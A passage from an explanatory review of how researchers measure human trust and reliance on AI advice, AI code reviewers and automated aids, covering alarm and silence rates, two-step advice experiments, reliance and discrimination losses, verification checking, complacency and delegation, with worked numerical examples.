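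Reliance on silence has received far less attention, although vendors deliberately make their tools quieter. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* (2026) reports that its AI reviewer comments in 71% of reviews and posts nothing in the other 29%, on the principle that "silence is better than noise". A higher threshold for commenting probably reduces false alarms, but it normally also increases misses, and the code in the 29% could contain anything from almost no defects to many.

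Developers appear to worry about both false alarms and missed problems. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 39% reported that AI reviewers make too many comments. One developer did not have "100% trust that [AI] has got everything", which is a doubt about whether the AI's silence means the code has no problems. A question about trust in the tool as a whole would not separate these two complaints.

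It can also be unclear whether an AI code review counts as an alarm or as silence. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on plausible but wrong code changes with known answers. In 106 reviews, the AI raised no concern. In 163 others, it named a specific functional concern but passed the change anyway, and in 21 it only hedged. A developer who reads only the verdict would treat all 290 as silence, though the comments in many of them contain something to follow up. Researchers have to decide which of these reviews count as alarms before they can calculate compliance and reliance rates, and a different decision would change both.

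The available figures for agents are mostly counts of alarms, such as when an agent stops to ask a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that on the most complex tasks, its coding agent Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. This doesn't show how many of the questions were necessary, or how often the agent went ahead when it should have asked. A user needs to know the latter before leaving the agent to work alone.

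An AI reviewer's alarms can become less trustworthy when the model that writes the code improves. Suppose the reviewer catches 90% of faulty changes and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 10% of the changes are faulty, half of its alarms are real. If the model improves and only 1% are faulty, the share of alarms that are real (PPV) drops to 8%, although the reviewer hasn't changed. The share of unflagged changes that are sound (NPV) rises from 98.8% to 99.9%. A team that still answered half the alarms would be following a habit from the older system. For most ratios of the harm from ignoring a real alarm to the effort wasted on a false one, it should now answer either all of them or none.

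### What the two rates need

Researchers can calculate the rates of compliance and reliance from a log of alarms, silences and responses, without knowing the outcomes. To judge whether the rates are appropriate, they also need the predictive values and an estimate of how serious each type of error is. As with the earlier measures, the system must stay the same while they collect the data, but here the base rate must also stay the same.

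Finding out whether alarms were correct is fairly easy, because operators investigate many of them anyway. The 116 alarms in the worked example are enough to estimate the PPV to within about 7 percentage points. Operators also learn about false alarms quickly, often within minutes. They learn about a miss only if the event later causes visible trouble, which may take months for a defect in code. Until then, they must decide how much to rely on silence without the feedback that students got after every trial.

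The hardest requirement to meet is a count of missed events. If nobody examines the silent cases, the two misses in the example go unrecorded, and the aid appears to have a hit rate and an NPV of 100%. Someone therefore has to check a random sample of silent cases. At the example's rate of 2 misses in 884 silent cases, they would need to check about 1,300 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.

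Deciding only whether to rely on silence takes fewer checks. If a miss is 20 times as harmful as an unnecessary response, operators can rely on silence when fewer than 4.8% of silent cases contain an event. Checking 62 randomly chosen silent cases and finding no misses would establish that with 95% confidence. If a miss is 1,000 times as harmful, the limit falls to 0.1%, and about 3,000 silent cases without a miss would be needed.

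## Accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice

An operator's response to an alarm or to advice is hard to interpret without knowing what they would have done anyway. Someone who gives the same answer as an AI may have followed its advice or reached that answer alone. To tell these apart, researchers ask people to answer a question before and after seeing the AI's advice.

This two-step design comes from research on how people use advice from other people. According to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), studies that replaced the human adviser with an AI surged around 2020, typically using models that predict a label. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), for example, participants made 50 predictions, each time giving an answer and a confidence rating before and after seeing the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis,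 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice, 20 of which used a two-step design.

### How far people follow advice

Suppose an operator answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI's advice is right on 80 of them. The operator's first answer is right on 50 of those 80 and wrong on the other 30. The operator switches to the AI's answer on 24 of those 30. The AI is wrong on the remaining 20 questions. The operator's first answer is right on 12 of these, but the operator keeps it on only 3 and switches to the AI's wrong answer on 9. On the other 8, the operator's first answer is also wrong. No other answer changes.

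The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the advice, here 91%. It makes the AI look more influential than it was, because 58 of the 91 answers matched before the operator saw any advice. The switch fraction counts only changes of mind. The operator and the AI disagreed at first on 42 questions, and the operator switched on 33 of them, or 79%. (A study that divided by all 100 questions would report 33%.)

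For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If an operator first estimates that a job will take 10 days, the AI's estimate is 20, and the operator settles on 13, the weight is 0.3. A weight of 0 means the operator ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The measure is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are the same, and when the two are close, small changes of mind can produce extreme values.

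None of these measures shows whether the operator was right to follow the advice. For estimates, if the operator and the AI make independent errors and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the most accurate blend gives the advice a weight of s²/(s² + a²), where s is the operator's typical error and a is the AI's. The best weight is therefore 0.2 when the AI's typical error is twice the operator's and 0.8 when it is half, in which case a weight of 0.3 is far too low.

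### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

For questions with right and wrong answers, many studies report overreliance as the share of wrong advice that people accept, and underreliance as the share of correct advice that they reject. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that these figures mix the effect of the advice with mere overlap between the person and the AI. They proposed two rates that leave out the cases where both started with the same answer:

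relative AI reliance = switches to correct advice / cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

relative self-reliance = correct first answers kept / cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

In the example, relative AI reliance is 24/30, or 0.80, and relative self-reliance is 3/12, or 0.25. Both would be 1 for someone who always recognised which answer was better.

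The operator would have scored 62 alone. Following the advice corrected 24 wrong answers and made 9 correct answers wrong, so the final score is 77. That is a large improvement, but accepting all the advice would have given 80.

The two rates also show how well the operator could tell good advice from bad. When they disagreed with the AI, they accepted 80% of its correct advice and 75% of its wrong advice, which is hardly any difference. Someone who accepted a random 79% of the advice would average a relative AI reliance of 0.79 and a relative self-reliance of 0.21. The two rates add up to 1 on average for anyone who accepts advice at random, whatever share they accept, and the operator's rates add up to 1.05.

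A change that raises relative AI reliance and lowers relative self-reliance may therefore only have made people more willing to accept advice. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found this pattern when the AI supported its advice with examples. Relative AI reliance was higher than with explanations that showed which features of a case mattered (99% confidence interval 0.3 to 32.9%), and relative self-reliance was lower than with no explanation (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 24.6%). The intervals are too wide to show whether people became better at telling good advice from bad. Reporting only one of the rates would have made the examples look like a clear success or a clear failure.

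### Eight combinations and three views

The first answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of classifying them. The traditional view is based only on the advice and the final answer. Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which the review calls the appropriateness view, covers only cases where the first answer and the advice disagree. The dominance view, which Federico Cabitza and colleagues introduced in 2023, classifies cases by whether the technology's influence on the person helped or harmed. Ten of the 22 studies used the traditional view, ten the appropriateness view and two the dominance view.

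| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Cases in the example | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Overreliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial underreliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 6 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
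| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 | Appropriate | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 9 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental overreliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 3 | Appropriate | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Underreliance | Not counted | Detrimental underreliance |
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

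In the traditional view, the 8 cases where the operator's first answer, the AI's advice and the operator's final answer were all wrong are overreliance, although the operator would have made the same mistakes without the AI. Schemmer and colleagues leave these cases out because three identical answers don't show whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves. They also see a major ethical difference between an AI that talks someone out of a right answer and one that fails to correct a wrong one, a difference the traditional view does not include. The traditional count is still useful when the operator's job is to catch the AI's errors, because that operator has failed in all 17 cases where a wrong answer got through.

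The 24 corrected answers are the main benefit of having an adviser. Under the dominance view, however, they count as "beneficial overreliance", because there the term covers any case in which the AI changed a person's answer, for better or worse. A reader who compares overreliance figures across studies has to check how each study defines the term.

The denominators also vary. In the example, the operator accepted 17 of 20 pieces of wrong advice, so overreliance in the traditional view is 85%. Counting only cases where the operator's initial answer was right makes it 9 of 12, or 75%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the same 9 cases by all 42 initial disagreements, which gives 21%.

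For yes-or-no questions, the traditional view's overall figure gives no information beyond accuracy. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) points out that operators can reach a correct decision on such questions only by accepting correct advice or overriding wrong advice, so the share of appropriate reliance equals the share of correct decisions.

The appropriateness view doesn't cover every case when a question has more than two options. Schemmer and colleagues assume that if the person and the AI are both wrong, they agree. But if the answer is A, the person can pick B while the AI recommends C. Switching from B to C is reliance on wrong advice, yet neither rate counts it. Ten of the 22 studies in the review included tasks with more than two options.

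### Separating the wrong rate from the wrong cases

In the example, the operator scored lower than the AI would have alone, which suggests that they should have relied on it more. But they lost more points by accepting wrong advice (9) than by rejecting correct advice (6), which suggests that they should have relied on it less. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) note the same contradiction in published studies and attribute it to a definition of appropriate reliance that combines two problems: accepting advice too often or too rarely, and accepting it in the wrong cases.

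Their method treats the final decision as a choice between the person's first answer and the AI's. The reliance level is the share of initial disagreements in which the person chooses the AI's answer. The method then compares four scores:

- The baseline (R₀) is the better of two fixed policies, always using the AI's answer or always using one's own.
- The benchmark (R) is the best expected score for a perfectly rational person who sees the case and both answers, and knows how likely each answer is to be right.
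- The constrained benchmark (Rᵐ) is the best expected score for the same rational person if they have to accept advice exactly as often as the real operator did.
- The behavioural score (B) is what the operator achieved.

The difference between R and R₀ is the most that anyone could gain by combining the two sources. Guo and colleagues use it as the unit for measuring two losses:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀)

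discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀)

Suppose the cases in the example contain enough information to show which answer is right whenever the operator and the AI disagree. The benchmark is then 92, because only the 8 shared mistakes remain, and the baseline is 80. The ideal operator accepts the AI's advice in 30 of the 42 disagreements. An operator who must accept it in 33 can score at most 89, by taking all 30 correct pieces of advice and 3 wrong ones. Reliance loss is therefore 3/12, or 0.25, and discrimination loss is 12/12, or 1.00. Telling the operator in the example to rely on the AI a little less would recover at most 3 points, and recovering the other 12 depends on recognising which advice is wrong.

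Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in this way. In one, a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, people answered questions from the US law school admission test with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People and the AI did better together than either did alone, but adding explanations did not improve the results further. Bansal and colleagues suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues confirmed that people relied on it more than was ideal, but found that this reduced performance very little. Performance suffered far more because people misjudged which questions to accept advice on. Training that lowered their general trust in the AI would have addressed the over-reliance, which was the smaller problem.

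The second reanalysis covered an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better at this than the participants that even a rational person would have gained little by considering their own answers as well as the AI's. Low scores in this experiment are therefore weak evidence of whether people can combine their judgement with an AI's.

The third experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be arrested again, tested the two-step design. Some participants answered before seeing the AI's prediction, while others saw it together with the question. Reliance loss was lower among those who answered first, and discrimination loss was slightly higher. Asking for a first answer may therefore improve the reliance being measured, so rates from two-step experiments could overstate how well people rely on the many tools that show an answer immediately.

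Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires the person to give a first answer and assumes that the final answer is either that one or the AI's, which rules out compromises between two estimates. They also acknowledge that discrimination loss can come from misjudging the AI or from misjudging oneself, and that the method does not separate these. Judgements of how likely each answer is to be right could help separate them.

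### Judging by the outcome or by what the operator could know

The benchmark also depends on how much information the cases contain. Suppose 28 of the 42 disagreements in the example are on routine questions, where the AI is right 25 times, and the other 14 are on unusual ones, where it is right 5 times. The table compares three operators: one who can tell nothing from a case about whether the AI is right, one who can tell routine questions from unusual ones, and one who can always tell whether the AI is right.

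| What the operator can tell | Best share of advice to accept | Best expected score | Best expected score when accepting 33 of 42 | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the case | 100% | 80 | 76.1 | 77 |
| Whether the question is routine or unusual | 67% | 84 | 82.6 | 77 |
| Which answer is right | 71% | 92 | 89 | 77 |

The operator accepted 79% of the advice. If nothing in the cases could have warned them of an error, they relied on the AI too little, and all nine of their rejections were poor decisions, including the three that turned out well. If they could have recognised unusual questions, they relied on it too much. Neither relative AI reliance nor relative self-reliance shows which conclusion is correct. When there are no warning signs, the best policy is to accept all the advice, which gives a relative self-reliance of zero.

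Schemmer and colleagues write that when an AI's errors are random, people should follow all of its advice if it is better than they are on average, and none of it if it is worse. They intend their two rates for tasks where a significant share of the errors are systematic, so that people have some chance of spotting them. A study that uses the rates therefore has to show that a significant share of the AI's errors were systematic.

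*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) named the two standards. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if the person accepted advice that turned out to be right or rejected advice that turned out to be wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if the person chose whichever source could be expected to do better. Guo and colleagues' benchmark is a way to calculate the strategy-graded standard.

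The strategy standard is fairer to the operator, who has to decide before the outcome is known, but it is harder to apply because someone has to establish what the operator could have known. In their main analyses, Guo and colleagues treated every case as unique, which in effect lets the ideal person learn the right answer from the data. This overstates what was achievable, and they call it an upper bound. They checked their conclusions with a lower bound, for which they grouped similar cases and estimated how well a person could do knowing only a case's group.

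Another possible check is to compare operators with experienced colleagues who have the same information. If the colleagues reject the AI's wrong advice much more often than its correct advice, the information contained some sign of which advice was wrong. If nobody can tell the two apart, better training is unlikely to help, and the AI or its display has to change. Outcome-graded rates are useful either way because they show how much harm the wrong advice did.

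How well operators can tell correct advice from wrong advice also depends on whether they can check it. In Fok and Weld's example, if an AI only states that a maze has a route to the exit, a person has to solve the maze to find out whether that is true, but if the AI draws the route, the person can check it in seconds. Fok and Weld listed 29 tasks from published studies of AI explanations. In the five where they judged that the explanation let people verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well without the explanations. The pattern is clear, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results had been published.

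### Advice that is almost always wrong

Some experiments study overreliance by making nearly all the advice wrong. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five such experiments with 3,132 participants. Each participant got six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had no AI, while others could ask an AI for advice or, in the last experiment, saw its advice automatically. The researchers chose questions that the model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong.

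In three of the experiments, some participants also gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one, and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | Declined to answer, no AI | Declined to answer, AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2, no stakes | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
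| 2, stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, no stakes | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, stakes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, no stakes | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With AI advice, people almost stopped saying they didn't know. They answered more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as "I don't know" responses. Only experiment 2 measured confidence. When nothing was at stake, it averaged 76 out of 100 with AI advice and 30 without it.

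Participants seem to have copied most of what they saw. From experiment 1b onward, the AI's advice came from 18 stored responses, three for each question. Two of the 18 contained an answer the researchers accepted as correct, a white uniform and a green turtle. Someone who copied every response would therefore score about 11% on average, and participants with AI and no stakes scored between 7% and 11%. Copying this much is unusual, since people in earlier research on advice typically moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate.

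Having money at stake made people in experiment 3 more careful. They requested advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 when no money was at stake, and got more answers right. But participants with AI still answered 92% of the questions, even though the payment rule made answering worthwhile only for someone more than 50% sure. They lost about 6 cents per question, while those without AI lost about half a cent.

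These results are strong evidence of overreliance judged by outcome. It is less clear that participants used a poor strategy, because that depends on how good they could expect the AI's advice to be. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that following the AI cannot have been sensible delegation, because its advice was usually wrong. But when the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest one and were often right on the others. A participant who assumed the assistant was about as good as a leading chatbot therefore had a reason to follow it, at least on questions where they had no answer of their own.

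An experiment of this kind also cannot measure calibration, which requires comparing people's trust or reliance at different levels of reliability. Because there is almost no correct advice to reject, it cannot detect underreliance, and there are almost no cases for measuring relative AI reliance. A person who rejects every AI answer would look ideal in this experiment, but that policy would score 62 instead of 77 in the worked example. The experiment cannot distinguish people who accept everything from people who accept most wrong advice but are better at recognising correct advice. The gap between confidence and accuracy also depends on the choice of questions, as it does for calibration curves.

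Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the advice is usually correct. They also didn't record participants' answers before they saw the advice, so the results can show that the advice reduced correct answers in the group as a whole, but not which participants would have answered correctly without it.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to testing calibration. It split 420 students into two groups, and the assistant argued for the correct answer on all four introductory questions for one group and on none of them for the other. On the last question, the assistant always argued against a correct answer that the participant was highly confident about. Comparing the two groups can show whether people adjust to an assistant's record.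 But because the last piece of advice is always wrong, the comparison can't show whether a less persuadable group became better at judging advice or only more stubborn.

### Participants and simulated AI

Most studies of appropriate reliance avoid this problem by mixing correct and wrong advice, but their participants and AI systems often differ from those in real work. Of the 22 studies in Raees and Papangelis's review, 20 used lay people or crowd workers, who do small online jobs for pay. The studies averaged about 309 participants, but 45% of them used tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. About half listed their choice of participants and tasks as a limitation.

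Expertise affects both rates. An expert's initial answer is right more often, so the expert has more chances to reject wrong advice and fewer to benefit from correct advice. An expert may also recognise errors that a crowd worker cannot. For example, low relative self-reliance among crowd workers judging medical cases would be weak evidence that radiologists' is also low.

Seven of the studies simulated the AI. Simulation allows clean comparisons, as in the older automation experiments, but the researchers choose the errors, and relative self-reliance depends heavily on how easy those errors are to notice. If the errors are more obvious than a real model's, participants will seem better at rejecting wrong advice than they would be at work, and they will seem worse if the errors are subtler.

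The review also found that most studies measured reliance in one-off interactions, so they reveal little about how people adjust to a system over months of use. Raees and Papangelis describe metrics for generative AI as highly underexplored, because its outputs often have no fixed ground truth and people can do more than accept or reject them.

### What these measures need, and what agent work lacks

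To calculate the two rates, researchers need a first answer, a piece of advice, a final answer and the ground truth for every case. Only cases where the first answer and the advice disagree count, so most scored cases may contribute nothing. In the worked example, only 12 of 100 scored cases count towards relative self-reliance, and the 95% confidence interval around 0.25 runs from about 0.09 to 0.53. Such cases become rarer as the AI improves. If operators' first answers are right in 60% of the cases where the AI is wrong, getting 100 cases for relative self-reliance takes about 830 scored cases when the AI is right 80% of the time, 3,300 at 95% and 16,700 at 99%.

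As with the earlier measures, outcomes can arrive late, but the AI and the mix of cases have to stay the same throughout. A model update can change both how often the advice is wrong and how easy its errors are to spot.

Work with AI agents usually doesn't meet even the first requirement. A person who asks an agent to fix a software fault or write a market analysis has no answer of their own, and producing one would mean doing the job they wanted to delegate. So if they accept a flawed analysis, a researcher can't tell whether the agent misled them or they would have made the same mistake without it.

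When participants did not answer before seeing the advice, researchers can sometimes use a control group to estimate how often people accepted it, as *Beyond AI advice* (2026) did. If 40% of people without AI disagree with its recommendation on a case, and only 10% of people with AI do, then 30 of every 40 people who would have disagreed seem to have accepted the advice, an acceptance rate of 75%. This method measures acceptance only for the group, and it requires many people to work on the same case with and without AI, which is practical for a set of medical images but rarely for a week-long software project.

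Another option is to leave out the first answer and score only what people do with the AI's output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), participants gave feedback on AI responses in writing projects. The study counted failing to detect an error as overreliance, and unnecessarily correcting or doubting an error-free response as underreliance. Like the traditional view, which it applies to written work, this method cannot separate errors that the AI introduced into someone's thinking from errors that the person would have made alone.

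Agents' outputs are also often only partly correct. Suppose an agent writes a report with 20 claims, 18 of them correct. The operator fixes one of the two errors, misses the other and wrongly changes one correct claim. If a researcher scores each claim, the operator accepted half of the wrong claims and rejected about 6% of the correct ones. If the researcher scores the report as a whole, the operator accepted a faulty report, which counts as one case of overreliance. Neither score reflects how much the errors matter, and the missed error could be a misspelt name or a figure that all the later calculations depend on.

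Disagreement is also less informative in open-ended work. If an operator would have built a program one way and the agent builds it another way, both versions may work, in which case there is no wrong answer to correct. The operator may also combine the two versions. Guo and colleagues' method does not allow for this, and Schemmer and colleagues would class it as collaboration rather than reliance.

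Researchers can still use the two-step design for small decisions within a longer task. For example, the operator can name the component they suspect caused a software fault before seeing the agent's diagnosis, and the eventual repair will often show which was right. Doing this on a random sample of tasks would limit the extra work, but the resulting rates would only measure how well operators judge diagnoses, not whether they should have accepted the rest of the agent's work.

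## Checking, intervening and delegating as signs of trust

Someone who gives an agent a week of programming work has no first answer of their own to compare with the agent's, but the computer can record how they supervise it. The record might show that they opened some files and skipped others, approved one command within two seconds and the next after a minute, or stopped the agent halfway through. Researchers infer trust from observable actions like these, called behavioural proxies. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) takes a list of them from Kohn and colleagues that includes verification, response time, intervention and delegation.

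A log can record every time operators check, intervene or delegate, without interrupting their work. But trust is only one possible cause of each action, and the log rarely records the other causes.

### How much checking is enough

Muir and Moray found that less trusting operators monitored more. But people also check because a rule requires it, because a mistake would be serious, or because they want to learn how the work is done. They skip checks when they are busy or wouldn't recognise an error. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that both experts and novices monitor an automated task less well when manual tasks compete for their attention. An operator who starts checking less may therefore have more work to do rather than more trust in the system.

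Researchers call too little checking complacency, which implies that they know how much would have been enough. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to this use of the word in 2000. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*, they wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals". They argued that even an ideal monitor misses some failures, because nobody can watch everything at once. For example, if the best rate for checking a dial is once every 30 seconds and a fault shows on it for only 10, an operator who checks at that rate will still miss two such faults in three. Moray and Inagaki therefore wanted researchers to work out the best rate first, and to call operators complacent only if they checked less often.

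The best rate depends on costs. Suppose an output has a 2% chance of containing an error, an undetected error costs 100 minutes, and a check takes 3 minutes and always finds the error in time to prevent the loss. Without a check, the expected loss is 0.02 × 100, or 2 minutes. The check costs 3, so not checking is sensible. At a 5% chance of error, the expected loss is 5 minutes and the check is worth making. With error probability p, loss L and checking cost c, checking pays when

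p × L > c

which in this example means when p is above 3%. An operator who never checks the 2% system looks blindly trusting in a log but has chosen the cheaper policy.

If a check finds only a share d of the errors, it is worthwhile when p × d × L > c, where p is the chance of an error, L is the time lost to an error that goes uncaught, and c is the time the check takes. Suppose an uncaught error loses 100 minutes and a check takes 3 minutes but finds only half the errors. The check is then worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above 6%, so an operator who expects errors 5% of the time is sensible to skip it. People who are worse at spotting errors also gain less from checking, so a low checking rate may reflect this rather than high trust.

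Operators who can tell risky outputs from safe ones should check only the risky ones. Suppose the average chance of an error is still 2%, but a fifth of the outputs have an 8% chance and the rest have 0.5%. With a perfect check, the average time lost per output, counting both checking and expected loss from missed errors, is 2 minutes for checking nothing, 3 for checking everything, and 1 for checking only the risky fifth (0.6 minutes of checking and 0.4 of expected loss). The ideal checking rate is now 20%. A second operator who checked a random 20% would have the same checking rate in the log but lose an average of 2.2 minutes per output, which is worse than never checking.

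Whether operators are judged complacent depends on the model used to judge them. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* assigned costs to the ways participants in a flight simulation divided their attention between tasks, one of them automated. In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, whereas in the arithmetic above, reliability can change which strategy is best. Applied to earlier data, the model showed that people with constantly reliable automation had monitored in a more costly way. A model in which reliability changed the best strategy might have led to a different judgement of the same people.

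### What people checked and what they needed to check

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), working in Berlin, found a way to set a standard for single decisions. In their study, *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. When something broke, an automated aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and proposed a repair. The students could test its diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and other readings. Each reading appeared only when they clicked on it and disappeared after 10 seconds, so the clicks recorded which readings each student had consulted.

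For each fault, the researchers had identified the readings needed to confirm the diagnosis. The verification score is the share of those readings that the student opened before ordering the repair, so a student who opened three of the five would score 0.6. This is a better measure than a count of clicks, because a nervous student might click on many readings without opening the one that contradicts the aid's diagnosis.

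On average, the students opened 60% of the readings they needed. The aid correctly diagnosed every fault it announced until the last, when it named the wrong one, and 74% of the 23 students ordered the wrong repair. Over the first nine faults, those who caught the mistake had opened an average of 89% of the readings they needed, compared with 49% for those who missed it. Students who checked more during routine work were thus more likely to catch the aid's mistake, although only six caught it.

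One in five of those who ordered the wrong repair had opened every relevant reading. They may have explained the contradiction away, or looked at the numbers without taking them in. An operator can therefore get a perfect score by bringing the evidence up on the screen without using it.

The score also leaves out Moray and Inagaki's question of whether the check was worth making. Before the false diagnosis, a student who had seen no errors in training had watched the aid diagnose 21 faults correctly. Adding one error and one success to that count, a common rule of thumb, gives about a 4% chance of an error next time. The students also had two other tasks to do. Whether a 4% chance justified opening every reading depends on how bad a wrong repair was compared with the time lost to checking, and the score includes neither. It measures how completely people checked, and incomplete checking is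 evidence of complacency only if complete checking was the right policy.

The experiment did show that checking is specific to a function. In training, half the students had experienced two faults that the aid failed to announce. In the main session, these students opened 19 readings a minute during quiet periods, compared with 14 for the others, and 18% of them overlooked the first unannounced fault, compared with 80% of the others. But they checked the aid's diagnoses no more thoroughly. Bahner and colleagues report that an earlier experiment from the same laboratory found the reverse. Students who met false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely while the aid was reporting no faults. A single checking rate for the whole aid would have obscured both results.

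By the second unannounced fault, the two groups were about equally good at noticing. The untrained students had apparently learned from one failure in the main session what the others had learned in training. Because a checking rate can change after a single failure, an average over a long session may not match the rate during any part of it.

### Where people look and how long they take

Eye trackers can record attention without requiring operators to click anything. Operators may look less at an automated display they trust, but they also look away when something else is urgent, and stare when a display is confusing or new. Skin conductance and brain activity are even harder to interpret as signs of trust, since stress and effort also change them.

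Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Eye-Tracking Characteristics*, trained a model to recognise from eye movements whether an operator trusted an automated surveillance system too much, too little or about the right amount. Ten participants decided whether to accept the system's alerts about suspicious aircraft and other targets, with 30 decisions at each of four reliability levels from 50% to 90%. The most informative features included how long the eyes rested and how long they took to jump between points. Wang and colleagues describe the model as effective.

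Such a model is limited by the labels it learns from. Participants rated their trust in a questionnaire after every six decisions, which gave 200 scores for 1,200 decisions. A second model, built on assumptions about how trust changes over time, filled in the rest. The first model's accuracy therefore measures how well it agrees with the questionnaire and those assumptions. The scores were on a 100-point scale with no fixed relation to a success rate, so using them to call an operator overtrusting raises the units problem again. Participants were also told the system's reliability before each round, so their answers may partly repeat that number.

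Response time is easier to collect, but can have several causes. Operators might accept an output quickly because they trust it, because the case is easy, because they are experts, or because they have stopped reading. They might accept it slowly because they doubt it or find it hard to follow. In desk work, the time between an agent's request and the user's approval also includes any time the user spent on other things, such as a phone call.

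### Taking over and handing over

Interventions look like a more direct sign of distrust, since the operator takes the work back. Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues studied them in *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (2021), using a game where 30 people defended cities from falling missiles. An agent aimed and the participant fired, but the participant could take over the aiming at any moment. Playing alone, some agents hit about 70% of the missiles and others about 30%. At each level of accuracy, one agent always missed in the same direction and another missed at random.

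Participants relied more on the agents with predictable errors, trusted them more and performed better with them, even when the agents were equally accurate. So how often people take over depends on whether they can anticipate a system's mistakes as well as on how often it makes them. Daronnat and colleagues estimated participants' trust ratings from the logs, but their models used performance and round difficulty as well as reliance. Taking over in a hard round may mean something different from taking over in an easy one.

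People intervene for reasons unrelated to the system's quality, such as because they enjoy the work or have changed their minds about what they want. The signaller who intervened far more on one of two trouble-free days than on the other presumably had the same opinion of the software on both.

Unlike checking or intervening, delegating means giving work to the AI. Goroza and colleagues designed a game to measure delegation on a continuous scale. Shapes travel along a conveyor belt, and the player decides what percentage of the sorting to give a robot called Otto, which can sort 20%, 50% or 80% of the shapes in time, depending on the round. The share delegated and Otto's capability are both percentages, but a match between them doesn't necessarily mean that the player's trust is calibrated.

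The share of work a player delegates to Otto usually shouldn't match Otto's capability. The game adjusts the belt's speed until a player working alone sorts 80% of the shapes. Suppose this player can sort everything up to that limit, and that Otto sorts each shape it receives with a probability equal to its capability. Delegating 20% of the shapes is then best at every capability level, because that is exactly the share the player can't sort. Together they sort 84%, 90% or 96% of the shapes, depending on Otto's capability. Delegating 80% to the most capable Otto would reduce the total from 96% to 84%. The right amount to delegate depends on the operator's own capacity, as the choice between manual and automatic control did in the plant studies.

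Developers' decisions to work without a coding agent may have little to do with distrust. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 59% of developers said they worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier. Wanting to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill was a reason for 51%, and 38% said that guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. The last reason involves a judgement of the agent's reliability, but the others could apply even to a perfect agent. Only 9% said that cost and usage limits did not affect their use of agents.

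It also matters whether people intend to check the delegated work. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) had 56 people inspect an AI's answers about a video, then asked whether, for a similar video in future, they would reject the AI, use it and verify the output, or delegate fully. A yes-or-no question about using the AI would have combined the last two options, even though only one includes a safeguard. The study calls the answers intended delegation because nobody had to hand over any real work.

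### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

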